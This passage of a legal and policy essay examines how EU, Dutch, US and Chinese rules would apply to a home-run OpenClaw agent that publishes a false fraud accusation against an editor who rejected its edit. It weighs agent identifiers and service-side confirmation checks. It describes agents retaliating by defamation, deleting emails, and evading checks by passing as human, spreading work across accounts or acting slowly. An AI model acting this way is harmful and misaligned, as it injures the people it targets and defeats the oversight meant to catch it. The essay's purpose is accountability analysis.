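Suppose a hobbyist in Utrecht runs OpenClaw at home with a rented model and has it improve articles on a volunteer-run history website. When an editor rejects one of its changes, the agent publishes a false article accusing her of fraud, much as MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh.

The Act's duties for users fall on "deployers". Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The hobbyist is therefore exempt from the rules for deployers, such as those on labelling some AI-written text. If the hobbyist used the agent to find freelance clients, that use would count as professional. The definition depends on the kind of activity, not on how much harm results.

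The law is less clear for hobbyists who build their own agents. The Act also has duties for "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Putting a system into service can include supplying it for one's own use, and the exemption for private use mentions only deployers. On a strict reading, somebody who rewrote OpenClaw and renamed it might be a provider, though an authority would have little reason to pursue a harmless case. Somebody who only installs a finished release is much less likely to count as one.

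OpenClaw's developers benefit from a different exemption. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they fall into one of three categories:

- **High-risk systems**, such as those meant for choosing job applicants or judging creditworthiness. A general assistant is not normally one of these. The overview *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that amendments in July postponed the duties for such uses by 16 months, which moves them from August 2026 to December 2027.
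- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring and some harmful manipulation. Since 2 December 2026 they have also included systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A false accusation of fraud is not on the list.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** These include systems meant to interact directly with people, which providers must design so that people know they are dealing with AI.

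The transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are the most relevant to OpenClaw because it sends emails and chat messages to people who may not know that software wrote them. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that the Commission's guidelines address open-source providers and include specific wording on agents. The Act may still apply to the foundation even though it is based in America. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* says the Act can apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

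The foundation might therefore have to make its agents identify themselves by default. This wouldn't help the editor much, because MJ Rathbun's website already identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and an operator can delete a line of default instructions.

A free licence may not be enough to qualify for the Act's open-source exceptions if the developer makes money from the software. Under the Act's introductory notes, these exceptions don't cover components that a company monetises, including through related services. Nous Research gives Hermes Agent away but sells access to models and connectors for it, so its claim to the exceptions is less secure than the OpenClaw Foundation's.

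The company that supplies the rented model has separate duties, such as documenting the model and, if it is among the most powerful, assessing and reducing large-scale risks. These duties concern the model as a whole and don't entitle the editor to compensation for one article.

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer and its open-source exemption appear to be unchanged from the original Act of 2024. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises the July amendments as delays, lighter requirements for some businesses and new prohibitions.

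### What liability law could still reach

The editor has better options outside the AI Act. She could sue the hobbyist for defamation or carelessness under Dutch law. She would probably have to show that the hobbyist was at fault, which is harder if the agent wrote the article without instructions. A message like "you respond, dont ask me", which MJ Rathbun's operator sent, could help her show fault. So could proof that the hobbyist learned of the article and left it online. Much of this evidence would be on the hobbyist's computer.

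Privacy law may also apply, even though the hobbyist acted privately. The GDPR exempts personal and household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same exemption in an earlier law narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read them. The editor could argue that the article is also public, and ask for its removal and for compensation. The hobbyist might reply that the agent, not its operator, chose to collect and publish the editor's information. Courts have not yet settled the limits of that defence.

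Product liability is less useful to her. Smith notes in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a revised EU directive brings strict liability for defective AI systems, so victims do not have to prove fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not damage to reputation. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If an agent had wiped a stranger's family photos, the stranger might have a claim against a company that sold a product built on OpenClaw, but probably not against the foundation.

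| Party | Duties under the AI Act | What the editor might obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | None as a deployer, because the use is private | Compensation or removal under defamation, negligence or privacy law |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Perhaps a duty to make agents identify themselves | Probably nothing |
| Model provider | Duties concerning the model as a whole | Probably nothing, unless she can prove fault |
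| Company hosting the article | None from hosting it | Removal, since a host that knowingly leaves illegal content online can become liable |

China's highest court also drew on existing laws, such as the Civil Code, in a 24-article opinion on AI disputes that it issued on 7 September, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). The opinion covers fault, platform liability and the burden of proof.

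All these claims against an operator require a name, which MJ Rathbun's operator never gave publicly.

### The American commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

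The OpenClaw Foundation is not one of the six. It could copy parts of the arrangement, and has already had outside engineers examine its code, but regular audits would be expensive for a non-profit that gives its software away. The audits would also cover only the official release, whereas much of what an agent does depends on the files, permissions and skills its operator has added. An internal safety team makes no sense for an individual operator.

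The commitments could still affect home users indirectly. Several of the companies sell access to the models that OpenClaw agents use, and an auditor could ask how the companies detect an agent that is harassing someone. Such audits would not cover an operator who runs a Chinese open-weight model at home.

### Identifiers for agents

Some proposals would work without the framework developer's help. Shambaugh has called for agents to be traceable to their owners, and China has begun to build a system for identifying them. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), citing state television, reports that a national standard of 26 June includes identity codes for agents. The standard is meant to let agents from different companies connect securely and to lower the cost of building them. In November, 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba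 and Tencent, signed a voluntary pact in which they promised ways to verify agents, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

In one possible version of such a system, the operator of a home agent proves their identity once to a registrar, perhaps a bank, and receives a secret signing key. The agent signs its requests with the key, and GitHub checks the signature before accepting a code change or a blog post. GitHub sees only a code number. If the agent defames someone, a court can order the registrar to reveal the name behind the number, and the registrar can cancel the key. This would work wherever the model runs and with any version of the framework.

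Somebody has to pay for the identity checks, and small websites would have to add the software that reads the signatures. A fee of a few dollars could deter a student who wants to try an agent for an afternoon, though it would matter little to a company.

The privacy objection is more serious. The registrar would hold a list of people who run agents, which a government or a thief might want. If an agent used one number everywhere, companies could link its operator's shopping, code and dating profile. A separate number for each service would prevent this linking, but the registrar would still hold the list. In a country that punishes dissent, a registry of agents that publish online would endanger their operators.

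Evasion is even easier, because an OpenClaw agent can use its operator's accounts and browser, omit the signature and pass as a person. To catch it, a service would have to make everyone prove that they are human, and a determined operator could then borrow or buy someone else's identity. Moltbook had verified human owners for few of its agents, which suggests that registration can also stay far from complete.

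Identifiers would therefore help most with careless operators, who have little reason to hide. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack but had taken care to hide the agent's activity from model providers, and so might not have registered.

### Checks by the services agents use

Services can also limit an account's actions without knowing whether a person or an agent controls it. Banks already ask customers to confirm unusual payments. A mail company could ask for confirmation on the owner's phone after 20 deletions in an hour. Without that confirmation, an agent would need ten hours to delete 200 emails, roughly the number Yue reportedly lost. She noticed the problem within minutes. A code-hosting site could delay the first public post from a new account.

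These checks work against local models and altered copies of OpenClaw, because the agent still needs the service to carry out the action. They also interrupt people clearing out old newsletters by hand. A company has to monitor its customers more closely to recognise unusual behaviour, which raises another privacy problem. An agent could stay under the limits by working slowly or spreading its work over several accounts. Confirmation requests offer no protection if the agent can read the phone's messages.

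A delay is most useful before an action that is hard to reverse. A delay before publishing a defamatory article would let the operator read it first, but it wouldn't stop an operator who wanted the article published.
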